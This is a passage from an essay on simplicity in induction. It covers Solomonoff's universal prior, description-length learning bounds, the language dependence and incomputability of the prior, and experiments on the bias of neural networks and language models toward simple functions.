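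Sterkenburg adds that we can rewrite every sum over programs as a mixture of hypotheses without mentioning short descriptions. In a later chapter on the method, he concludes that dominance explains the success of Solomonoff induction and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds.

He is right about the proof, but a preference for short descriptions is harder to remove than this suggests, because Levin's enlarged list includes universal priors among its own entries, and one of them uses the weights 2^-K. Suppose someone who dislikes short hypotheses cuts the weight of the fair coin from 2^-100 to 2^-1,000,000. By itself, the new weight guarantees only that the mixture loses at most a million bits more than the fair coin. But if the entry that uses the weights 2^-K has a weight of 2^-200 in the new mixture, the mixture loses at most 200 bits more than that entry, which loses at most 100 bits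 more than the fair coin. The mixture therefore loses at most 300 bits more than the fair coin.

A mixture of everything on Levin's list therefore has Solomonoff's preference for short descriptions, up to a constant. This fits Sterkenburg's view that dominance is what matters, since the preference is a by-product. The result is little help in practice, because the constant can be arbitrarily large and a learner with a short list of hypotheses may have no other entry that makes up for a badly underweighted one.

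The assumption of a computable source needs its own defence. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that "Nature is not (to my knowledge) hampered by the same computability restrictions" as statisticians. Sterkenburg (2016) suggested applying the restriction to forecasters instead. If every prediction method people can design is computable in the weak sense he uses, the universal prior will eventually predict as well as any of them, whatever the source of the data.

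By 2026 Sterkenburg had become more doubtful, because nobody can compute the universal prior's predictions, and any computable approximation loses the guarantee. He now thinks that the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. In his view, a designer would do better to think hard about which inductive bias a learning method has and which it should have.

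### A bound on errors from description length

Statistical learning theory, the main mathematical framework for machine learning, gives guarantees for a limited amount of data. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) illustrates it with an underwater camera that photographs whatever swims past. Someone labels some of the pictures as sea bass or not, and a learning program looks for a rule that uses the size and brightness of what is pictured to tell sea bass from everything else.

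A rule's training error is the fraction of the labelled pictures it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new picture wrong. The theory assumes that all the pictures, old and new, are drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution.

Suppose there are m labelled pictures, and a prefix code fixed in advance describes each rule in some number of bits, L. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − d, every rule satisfies

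true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2m))

The proof starts with a single rule chosen before anyone has seen the pictures. Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability that the rule's training error is too low by more than e is at most exp(−2me²). A program that tries many rules is more likely to find one whose training error is too low by chance, so we divide the permitted probability of failure, d, among the rules. A rule of L bits gets the share d × 2^-L, and the shares sum to at most d by the Kraft inequality. Setting exp(−2me²) equal to a rule's share and solving for e gives the square root.

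With 10,000 pictures and d = 0.05, a rule of 100 bits has an allowance of

√((69.3 + 3.0) / 20,000) ≈ 0.06

If it gets 10 per cent of the labelled pictures wrong, its true error is at most about 16 per cent. For a rule of 5,000 bits, the allowance is

√((3,465.7 + 3.0) / 20,000) ≈ 0.42

Even if this rule gets every labelled picture right, the bound guarantees only that its true error is at most 42 per cent, which is not much better than guessing. Reducing its allowance to 0.06 would take about 480,000 pictures. A rule that stored the 10,000 labels would need at least 10,000 bits, and its allowance of 0.59 would be too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful.

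Incompressible detail affects this bound in two ways. If murky water causes one label in ten to be wrong at random, a short rule doesn't have to reproduce the mistakes. They only raise its training error to about 10 per cent, and the bound remains informative. If the right labels instead depend on thousands of separate facts that no short rule captures, the bound is still true, since it doesn't assume a simple world, but it guarantees very little. A long rule might still predict well, because the bound is only an upper limit.

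The proof also works for shares unrelated to length, as long as someone fixes them before seeing the data. A rule with share w × d then has ln(1/w) in place of L ln 2. Sterkenburg quotes Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, who concede in their textbook that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules for the 10,000 pictures. With equal shares, each has an allowance of 0.0223. If we give half of the total to one favourite, its allowance falls to 0.0136, while that of every other rule rises only to 0.0230. These allowances are the same whether the favourite is simple or contrived.

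### Simplicity as a learning strategy

Sterkenburg looks for a role for simplicity in sets of rules rather than in single rules. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a set is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can divide three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie on one line, but they can't divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so the dimension of this set is three. The set of sine waves has infinite dimension, even though only one number, the frequency, can be adjusted.

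Sterkenburg considers this a plausible measure of simplicity, because a set with a low dimension can fit fewer patterns. Unlike description length, it doesn't change when we redescribe the rules. If the dimension is finite, and only then, a large enough sample makes the training errors of all the rules reliable estimates of their true errors at once, whatever the distribution.

The set of polynomial curves of all degrees has infinite dimension. A learner can still use these curves by sorting them into sets by degree and adding a penalty to each curve's training error that grows with the dimension of its set. This is called structural risk minimisation.

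Sterkenburg's defence is a means-ends argument. To get these guarantees for a very rich set of rules, we have to sacrifice some fit for simplicity. We should want the guarantees, so we should make that sacrifice. He shows that minimising the training error alone can't provide them, but concedes that he hasn't ruled out every other method. He mentions one possible exception, cross-validation, which tests rules on data held back from training.

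The argument doesn't require the best rule to be simple. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald, who says that preferring simple models when data are scarce is a strategy, and that strategies are "clever" or "stupid" rather than true or false.

I think the distinction between a search strategy and a simplicity prior is worth keeping, and it limits what the argument can support. A learner can use a strategy to decide where to look first without adopting a simplicity prior, which makes a straight boundary more probable than a curved one. The strategy doesn't require the individual rules to be simple, since a set containing only one very complicated curve has the lowest possible dimension. Someone has to decide how to sort the rules into sets, and the guarantees hold for any sorting chosen in advance.

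### Norton's background facts

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton denies that any universal principle makes the simpler of two adequate hypotheses more likely to be true. In his view, a good appeal to simplicity is an indirect appeal to background facts, which differ so much from case to case that "simplicity" has no single meaning.

Sterkenburg reports that Norton identifies three such facts for curve fitting. They concern how errors enter the data, which variables and curves suit the subject, and whether the curves we try first correspond to the stronger or more probable processes.

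The student's falling ball fits this account. Suppose the student tries a constant, then a straight line, then a quadratic, and stops because the quadratic fits. This procedure works because gravity near the ground gives the ball an almost constant acceleration. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the same procedure would lead to higher and higher degrees as the record grew, while a sine curve would fit at once. A student who knew some physics would start with sine curves. Treating the coin tosses as noise also relies on background knowledge about coins.

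Sterkenburg finds Norton's account too coarse, because the guarantees of structural risk minimisation hold even if the chosen order doesn't match the facts. But the order does affect how much data the learner needs. Sterkenburg discusses a 2022 paper by Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues, who compared learning with and without a preference for the simpler of two sets of rules. The preference gave a better guarantee if the truth lay in the simpler set and a worse one if it lay in the other.

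The two views conflict less than they seem to. Sterkenburg can justify having some order of preference among hypotheses without knowing the facts, and Norton can explain why one order works better than another. Norton's explanation matters more to a student with only 40 measurements, because a guarantee that becomes useful after 40,000 measurements doesn't help them.

### Whether simplicity helps with decisions

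The economist Charles Manski doubts that the principle is true or useful. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he says he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He adds that simplicity and complexity coexist throughout the universe, as when organic molecules combine into cells, plants and mammals. By itself, this coexistence is weak evidence against a simplicity prior, because short laws can produce complicated results.

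Manski's question about decisions is harder to answer. In 1953, Milton Friedman advised economists to use simplicity as one criterion for choosing among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Manski objects that Friedman never explained why economists should choose a single hypothesis when they could report what each plausible one predicts.

Suppose a patient has a rare condition that nobody in a drug trial had. One hypothesis is that the drug will shorten his illness by a day, as it did for everyone in the trial. Another, ten bits longer, is that it kills one in ten people with his condition. The trial results fit both hypotheses equally well. A doctor who adopts only the shorter one will prescribe the drug and ignore the danger.

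A doctor who uses a simplicity prior as a mixture would keep both hypotheses. With weights in the ratio of 1,024 to 1, the risk of death is about 1 in 10,000, which the doctor can compare with the benefit. Mixtures therefore avoid Manski's objection to choosing a single hypothesis. But if the second hypothesis were five bits longer instead of ten, the risk would be about 1 in 330, and the right decision might change. The doctor would need a good reason to trust the number of bits, and the trial data could not provide one.

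Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, raise the same worry about Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known 2007 definition of machine intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity can matter for computation, but they see no good reason to think that simple environments are more likely.

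The arguments for giving simple hypotheses more weight mainly concern missing data. In July 2025, only 67.1 per cent of households responded to the main monthly survey of the US labour market. Suppose a survey with this response rate finds that 60 per cent of respondents favour a policy. The true figure is about 40 per cent if all the non-respondents oppose it, and about 73 per cent if they all favour it. Surveying ten times as many people with the same response rate would not narrow this range. The simplest hypothesis is that non-respondents have the same opinions as respondents, which gives 60 per cent.

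Neither dominance nor the learning bound helps here. Dominance limits the loss on data that the forecaster eventually sees, and the learning bound assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. The forecaster never sees the non-respondents' opinions, so a mistaken preference for the simplest hypothesis could go uncorrected forever.

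## How the choice of language changes what counts as simple

In the drug example, making the alarming hypothesis five bits shorter raised the estimated risk of death about thirtyfold and might have changed the doctor's decision. The choice of universal computer alone can make a five-bit difference. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters, but the limit can be too loose to be useful with a finite amount of data.

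### What the invariance theorem leaves open

The theorem rests on what *Law without law* (2017) calls one of the most important facts in computer science, that a universal computer can simulate every other computer. If the translator that lets one universal computer, U, run the programs of another, V, has c bits, then

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, for every x

The reverse inequality holds with a second constant, so as a record grows, the difference between its complexity per symbol on the two machines shrinks toward zero. Sterkenburg points out that this holds only if we fix the machines first. If we start with a particular record and then choose the machines, the difference between its two complexities "can be literally anything".

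Suppose V prints the student's million coin tosses when its program is the single bit 0. When the program starts with a 1, V skips that bit and runs the rest as U would. V is universal, and its shortest program for any string is at most one bit longer than U's. Yet the tosses take about a million bits on U and one bit on V. The theorem still holds, because the translator that lets U run V's programs has to contain the tosses.

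Choosing a different language V doesn't get around the counting argument, but it lets a critic choose which strings to favour. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls this the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory, because one could pick a language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data.

Constants much smaller than a million bits can matter. On the first page of the notebook, the law of fall took 300 bits to state and saved 12 bits per reading, so using it gave a shorter description from the 26th reading on. In a language that needs 500 bits to state the law, this happens only from the 42nd reading on, so the student, who has 40 readings, would conclude for now that the distances are patternless. If the law took a million bits to state, the student would need more than 83,000 readings before using it gave a shorter description.

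Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with even less data. An unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we know only that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, so that 0 maps to 0. But the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder after division by 19, fits equally well and maps 0 to 9. In a language with a single symbol for that cubic, the cubic is the shorter hypothesis, because the function that leaves every number unchanged is written as the cubic minus (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

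The past success of our usual language supports its future success only for someone who already has a bias of some kind. Ebtekar and colleagues argue this with the kind of count that made it impossible to learn about the ravens. For each possible value at 0, exactly one in 19 of the functions that fit the three observations gives that value, so the observations don't favor any value. The same count applies if we treat each past problem as one observation and the next problem as the unknown value.

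A forecaster who keeps receiving data will eventually recover from a bad choice of language, but an agent that has to act may not, because its actions determine which data it sees. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions. For any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected future rewards do not fall too close to zero.

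Some researchers have looked for a natural machine that would settle which language to use. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* treats the choice of machine as equivalent to the choice of a scheme for encoding other machines, because it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller started from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. He studied a random process in which universal computers emulate one another, hoping it would settle into stable probabilities for the different machines. He proved that no such probabilities exist for the set of all computers, and he suspects that every other attempt to find a natural machine must fail too. His method does better on some smaller classes of computers, but it still requires someone to choose the class.

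### A computer with a map of the Earth built in

V is obviously contrived. A less contrived machine, E, has a map of the world's coastlines built in. If a program for E starts with 0, E runs the rest as U would. If it starts with 1, E does the same but also lets the program read the map.

Suppose E is the same language as U, but with a map of the Earth built in. Suppose also that the map takes a billion bits to describe on U, and Iceland's outline alone takes 200,000. On E, a program can find the land at 65 degrees north and 19 degrees west and trace its edge. The coordinates, to the nearest degree, take 16 bits. If the tracing routine takes 500 bits, the outline takes a little over 500 bits to describe on E. Descriptions that do not use the map are one bit longer on E than on U.

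Suppose a ship sails around Iceland and records every hundred metres which way the shore turns. A forecaster who predicts these turns with E's prior loses a few hundred bits over the whole voyage, while one who uses U's prior might lose 200,000. Dominance guarantees only that the second forecaster will never fall more than about a billion bits behind the first.

The two machines are related by a simple formula:

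K_E(x) = 1 + the smaller of K_U(x) and K_U(x given the map)

A program can always ignore the map, so K_E(x) is within a few bits of the conditional complexity of x given the map. Building knowledge into the language therefore has nearly the same effect as supplying it as input. Similarly, if U receives a description of any universal computer V as input, it can run V's programs with a fixed-length simulator that is the same for every V.

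This changes the objection based on incompressible detail. Coastlines, genomes and chronicles take a great many bits to describe from nothing, but everyone who studies them already has some background knowledge. A learner needs only the bits that this knowledge doesn't supply. A coastline that has no short description from nothing may have a very short one for someone with a map. The dispute about languages then becomes one about which background knowledge is legitimate.

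V also has background knowledge, namely the student's tosses, and no formula distinguishes it from E. They differ in where that knowledge came from. The ship's forecaster could have bought the map before the voyage, whereas the student could design V only after recording the tosses. One remedy is to add k bits to the description whenever someone picks one of 2^k machines after seeing the data. There are 2^1,000,000 machines like V, one for each possible record, so choosing the right one adds back the million bits that V seemed to remove.

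### Putnam's diagonal proof

Even if everyone agreed on a language, nobody could calculate the universal prior in it. One way to see this is through an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to find formal rules for learning from evidence. In Sterkenburg's version of the argument, Putnam showed that no computable predictor can converge to the right predictions on every computable sequence.

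A computable predictor is an algorithm that uses the bits so far to assign a probability to the next bit. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence as follows.

1. Run the predictor before any bits have appeared. If it gives 1 a probability of at most one half, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
2. Run the predictor on the bits written so far, and choose the next bit by the same rule.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

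These instructions are a program with the predictor inside it, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gave the bit that came next a probability above one half, so its predictions do not converge to the right ones. It loses at least one bit at every step, while a rival that runs the three instructions loses nothing. (If the predictor gives its probabilities only approximately, a threshold slightly above one half works just as well.)

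The sequence can be simple. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple computable predictor. After n bits, of which k were 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability starts at one half, so we write 1. It then rises to 2/3, so we write 0. That returns it to one half, so we write 1 again. Putnam's construction therefore produces 101010..., an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never learns.

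We could mix Laplace's rule with a hypothesis that the bits alternate. The mixture would learn this pattern, but it is still a computable predictor, so there is a sequence on which it fails. We could add that sequence to the mixture too, but each addition makes the predictor slower and leaves another sequence on which it fails.

Generating a sequence that makes a predictor fail takes about as much computation as running the predictor, however, so these sequences become harder to produce as predictors become more sophisticated. For a very sophisticated predictor, it is hard to see how a river or a planet could produce one by accident, though an opponent with a copy of the predictor could do it on purpose.

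### Approximating the universal prior

The universal prior escapes Putnam's argument only because it violates the second condition. An algorithm can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^-length for each one that prints x. The estimate never falls, but the algorithm can never determine how far it is below M(x).

Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios. Suppose that after an hour the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) are 0.2 and 0.5, so the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.4. A day later, the first estimate might rise to 0.3, which raises the probability to 0.6. If the second estimate then rises to 0.9, the probability falls to one third. The ratio eventually converges, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one.

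Sterkenburg proves that no method can approach the universal prior's predictions steadily from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the method's lower bound on the probability of another 1 rises above one half, then writing a 0 and starting again. Each run of 1s must end, because a sequence that continued with only 1s would be computable, and the universal prior's probability of another 1 would approach one. The resulting sequence is also computable, so the universal prior's predictions should converge to it too. But the prior gives another 1 a probability above one half just before each of the infinitely many 0s, which is a contradiction.

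To get a forecast by a deadline, we have to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg argues that if no computable rule determines this, we can hardly claim that we can get the forecasts in practice.

Some approximations still have useful guarantees. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that runs all programs in parallel and gives each program prefix of n bits a share 2^-n of the computing time. It competes with every predictor that is both short and fast, but the slowdown grows exponentially with the predictor's length. A 50-bit predictor would get about one part in 10^15 of the time, so if it needed one second on its own, it would need about 36 million years here.

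### Neth's dilemma

The universal prior depends on the choice of language, and it is incomputable. Its defenders usually reply to the first problem that universal priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and to the second that we can use computable approximations. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that these replies undermine each other, and Sterkenburg draws the same conclusion from Putnam's proof.

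The first reply depends on dominance. Any two universal priors dominate each other up to a constant, so they assign probability zero to the same events. Apart from complications with semimeasures, this is what the Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires for their forecasts to merge. But every computable probability distribution assigns probability zero to at least one computable sequence, the one that Putnam's construction produces from it. Two computable approximations may each assign positive probability to a sequence to which the other assigns zero, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that their forecasts will merge.

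Two forecasters can even disagree more after seeing the same data. Suppose one uses Laplace's rule. The other puts half of the initial probability on Laplace's rule and half on the hypothesis that 1s and 0s alternate forever, starting with a 1. Both then see 20 bits that follow this pattern. Laplace's rule gave those bits a probability of about one in 3.9 million, so the second forecaster is now almost certain that the alternation will last forever. The first still gives that a probability of zero. More alternating bits bring their disagreement closer to its maximum of 1.

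Sterkenburg notes that any computable method counts as an approximation of the universal prior for some choice of universal computer and finite limits. This includes these forecasters, however crude they may seem. We could design the computer so that, within those limits, it has time to emulate only the machine we want.

Neth argues that if all approximations had to agree about what is impossible, they would all rule out some computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. A defender might also claim to hold the universal prior itself and use approximations only to report it, but it is doubtful that a person or a machine can hold a prior that no physical process could compute.

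The dilemma is sound but easy to overstate. If two computable mixtures have the same hypotheses on their lists, they agree about what is impossible, and their predictions will merge however different their weights. In the example, the second forecaster's list includes the first forecaster's rule, so the second's loss never exceeds the first's by more than one bit. Approximations do lose the guarantee that covers every computable pattern, so a defender who relied on it to show that the choice of language is harmless needs another argument.

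### An information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring simplicity relative to an "information vantage point", which is everything the forecaster already has access to. This approach does not depend on convergence. In their example, someone with no resources needs the full text of *Hamlet*, someone with a decompression program needs only a compressed file, and someone with an internet connection needs a single command. For a reader who knows the play or where to find it, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough.

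They give a universal computer U a second input tape, q, which holds all this information. They suggest thinking of q as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that U prints something beginning with x when it runs a random program with access to q. The machine with the built-in map is the special case in which q contains only the map.

Their main result compares this prior with any rival predictor on any record x:

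loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ information in the rival's code about x + a constant

The information is the number of bits that someone who already has q would save in describing x if they also had the rival's code. The constant depends only on U. A rival with the student's tosses in its code beats M^q by about a million bits, and its code contains about a million bits of information about the tosses. A rival whose code includes an endless string of irrelevant random bits has hardly any advantage, but its code is infinitely long, so an ordinary bound based on code length would be useless there.

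A second theorem limits how rival predictors can arise. A short program that starts from q, even with random bits, cannot on average produce code with more information about x than the program's own length, apart from a constant. If people's thinking is a computable process that starts from q, they cannot expect to invent a predictor that does much better than M^q. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude only that no realistic alternative will do substantially better than M^q, not that M^q will predict accurately.

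The proposal handles background knowledge well by allowing the forecaster to use anything they have before the data arrive. This rule allows the map if it is on board when the ship sails, but excludes V's copy of the tosses. Two people with different information will have different priors, but that is much less troubling than differences caused by an arbitrary choice of machine.

The order in which q stores its contents is still arbitrary, and it affects how many bits it takes to find them. If q holds 10^24 bits, an address takes fewer than 100 bits, so rearranging q can't change the description length of a single item by much more than that. A change of that size is negligible over a long record, but it is far more than the five bits that could change the doctor's decision.

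The forecaster also has to decide whether past data belong in q or in the sequence to be predicted. Suppose the past consists of n zeros. If they are part of the sequence, the probability that the next bit is a 1 tends to zero as n grows. If they are in q and the forecaster starts afresh, that probability stays above some fixed positive number however large n is. Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new episode, while treating everything as one sequence gives a better guarantee for the total.

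Musat describes the proposal as a possible solution to language dependence, and it mostly answers that half of Neth's dilemma. The guarantee applies to every finite record, so a defender no longer has to claim that different languages will eventually agree.

It does not answer the other half. Ebtekar and colleagues list Neth among the critics of Solomonoff's theory, but they set aside the problem of limited computing time. M^q is no more computable than the original prior, so anyone who uses it has to approximate it. Putnam's construction works just as well on a predictor that can read q, and two approximations with the same vantage point can still have different fatal sequences.

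The guarantee also covers only log loss, which lets a forecaster hedge. If the forecaster must name the next bit and is scored on its number of mistakes, there is a sequence on which the bit with the higher probability under M^q is wrong every time. Over a million bits, that makes a million mistakes, while the better of "always 0" and "always 1" makes at most 500,000. No program with access to q can generate this sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would arise naturally. They suspect that a similar bound holds for other ways of scoring but have not proved one.

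## The bias towards simple functions in neural networks

Engineers who want a system to learn a model of the world train neural networks instead of approximating the universal prior. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units and contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit the data. No step in this procedure takes the length of a program into account.

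A large network often has far more weights than training examples, so it could fit the examples in an enormous number of ways. Classical statistics suggests it should fit the noise too and then predict badly. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why this doesn't happen. One possible answer is that networks already have something like a simplicity prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea most directly.

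### Random networks and Boolean functions

A Boolean function takes a list of bits and returns one bit. With seven input bits there are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a column of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such columns. If the inputs are listed in numerical order, the function that returns the first input bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. By the counting argument, nearly all the other columns look like the results of coin tosses.

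Mingard and colleagues used a network of ten layers, each 40 units wide, which is large enough to compute every one of these functions. They gave the untrained network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of draws that produce a function is its prior probability. They compared this probability with a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which counts the words a compressor adds to its dictionary as it reads the column. This measure is a substitute for K, which is uncomputable.

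The probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. If all functions were equally probable, 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Two of the team had already reported this bias in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). That paper left open whether the bias caused the networks' good predictions, because there was no easy way to change the bias and see the effect.

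The 2025 experiments changed the bias towards simple functions by using units that squash their input with the tanh function. In these networks, the bias depends on the spread (the standard deviation) of the random weights. As the spread grows, the network becomes chaotic, so small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, much as errors grow in the Bernoulli shift. The bias then weakens.

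Mingard and colleagues trained networks with a spread of either 1 or 8 on 64 of the 128 answers until they got all 64 right, then tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training answers, and a learner that picks one of these functions at random does no better than chance on the other 64 answers. When the target function was simple, the networks with a spread of 1 made clearly fewer errors than the chaotic networks, which had a spread of 8. When the target was very complex, both did badly. The chaotic networks typically found functions more complex than the target, while those with a spread of 1 most often found simpler ones.

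The two networks and the random learner would do equally badly on average over all 2^128 targets. This is a no-free-lunch theorem, and it follows from the same kind of count that made it impossible to learn about the ravens. The bias helps only because the targets people care about are not spread evenly over all possible columns.

The team also set a hard limit on complexity and discarded every function above it. As they raised the limit past the complexity of the target, the random learner's errors increased steadily. The errors of the network with a spread of 1 hardly changed, because it rarely learned the more complex functions even though it could.

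### Why the bias has to be steep

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the chaotic network makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But this bias is too weak to offset how quickly the number of functions grows with complexity. Roughly 2^K functions have complexity K, so each extra bit doubles their number. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^-K, the two effects cancel out, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. The team found a nearly flat distribution of this kind for a spread of 1. For a spread of 8, the total probability rises exponentially with complexity.

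A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much depends on the rate of decline. Suppose each function's prior weight is 2^(-αK), and the target has a complexity of 30 bits, so that its weight is 2^(-30α). A function unrelated to the target fits m training answers by luck with probability 2^-m. Together, the lucky functions of complexity K weigh about

2^K × 2^(-αK) × 2^-m = 2^((1 - α)K - m)

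If α is 1 and there are 64 training answers, the lucky functions have a total weight of 2^-64 at each level and about 2^-57 over all 128 levels. The target's weight, 2^-30, is more than 100 million times larger. If α is one half, the lucky functions at the top level alone have a total weight of about 1, which is about 33,000 times the target's weight of 2^-15. This second learner still assigns any given 30-bit function about 6 × 10^14 times the probability of any given 128-bit one.

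A slightly weak bias makes little difference in such a small problem. With α at 0.9, the target overtakes the lucky functions after about 44 training answers instead of 38. But with twenty input bits, a column has more than a million answers, and the lucky functions can have about that many bits of complexity. The same 30-bit target then needs about 50 training answers if α is 1 and about 105,000 if α is 0.9. This calculation ignores functions that differ from the target in only a few places, which would add some small errors. The bias therefore has to be closer to 2^-K in larger problems.

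A bias towards simple functions can also be too strong, which would make complex targets very hard to find. Mingard and colleagues could not test this because they found no way to make the bias much stronger.

### From random weights to trained networks

Because training differs from drawing weights at random, the team applied Bayes' rule to the probabilities from the random draws and compared the result with the functions that trained networks found. The calculation predicted the main features of how complex those functions would be, for different targets and different numbers of training answers. In this small system, then, most of the bias is present before training begins, because far more settings of the weights produce a given simple function than a given complex one.

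They found a similar pattern with 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small colour photographs. Networks with a larger spread or more layers, which are more chaotic, made more errors on new images. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased network's advantage shrank.

The image results are weaker evidence, because the networks are too large for the full Bayesian calculation. Both sets of results might instead be explained by a bias towards giving similar inputs the same answer. A chaotic network treats similar inputs as unrelated, so it lacks this bias as well as the bias towards short descriptions, and these experiments don't separate the effects of the two. Targets that are easy to describe but give similar inputs different answers would help to separate them.

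Mingard and colleagues try to explain only why networks with so many weights predict well at all, not why one good network beats another. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds.

### Language models and other people's data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, had argued more broadly that networks and real data share a preference for low complexity. They first applied the counting argument to random labels. A classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can save only about 10,000 bits on a million random yes-or-no labels, or 1 per cent. But with the help of a trained network, they could encode the labels of most of the real data sets they tried in far less space.

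One test of language models used number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text, so it might have learned this bias from its training. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. These also produced simple sequences far more often than complex ones, and trained versions had a stronger bias. However, the test used a narrow measure of complexity, the length of the repeating block in a ten-symbol sequence, so 0000000000 counted as 1 and 0101010101 as 2. A model that tends to repeat itself would pass this test without any wider bias towards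 short programs.

Goldblum and colleagues gave convolutional networks, which are designed for images, tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, with each column turned into a pixel. The networks predicted well, although the resulting pictures had no spatial structure. A learning bound based on the length of the compressed network, like the one for the sea bass, came close to the actual error. This is better evidence that the bias is general, because the built-in assumptions about images could hardly have helped.

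In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested the generality of language models by using them to compress files. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a specialised image format, reached 58.5 per cent on the photographs, and FLAC, a specialised audio format, reached 30.3 per cent on the speech.

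These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each data set was only one gigabyte. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, compressed the first billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of their original size, but to 1,408.9 per cent when the weights were counted. A two-part description, made up of the model and the compressed data, is therefore much larger than the one-gigabyte file itself. The receiver can instead repeat the training, as with tufazip, whose total for the same file is about 10.5 per cent.

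Delétang and colleagues also trained small networks on Wikipedia alone. One with 3.2 million weights compressed the Wikipedia file to 17 per cent of its original size but more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. It was the same general type of network as the large models, so whatever simplicity bias it had before training did not make it a general compressor afterwards. Training had fitted its predictions closely to text. The large models were bigger and were also trained on more varied data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered more.

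In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) added a preference for simple rules by hand. They asked GPT-4 for six possible rules for small puzzles with coloured grids. They weighted each rule by the share of cells it got right, multiplied by a simplicity score from 1 for the shortest rule to 0 for the longest. The forecasts were less confident than those of a Bayesian average with equal priors, which they count as an advantage. Simplicity may not be the cause, because their method also penalises errors less. A rule that gets nine-tenths of the cells right keeps nine-tenths of its simplicity score, while in the Bayesian average every wrong cell cuts a rule's weight sharply. Their method also gives the longest rule no weight, even if it is the only one that fits.

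### Small weights and short programs

In practice, engineers often strengthen whatever bias a network has with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Musat proved in 2026 that, for one class of networks, small weights and short programs are closely connected. Every weight in these networks is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ. The size of a network is the sum of its weights, each taken without its sign and raised to a power p (in ordinary weight decay, p is 2). For the smallest network that computes a function f,

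size / δ^p ~ K(f) / log K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

To see why, consider a network with N non-zero weights, all as small as the step allows. Its size divided by δ^p is N. Listing the positions of these weights takes about log N bits each, so the network is equivalent to a program of roughly N log N bits, and K(f) can't be much larger than that. Conversely, a pattern of zero and non-zero weights can store any program at nearly log N bits per non-zero weight, and a small fixed part of the network can read and run the program.

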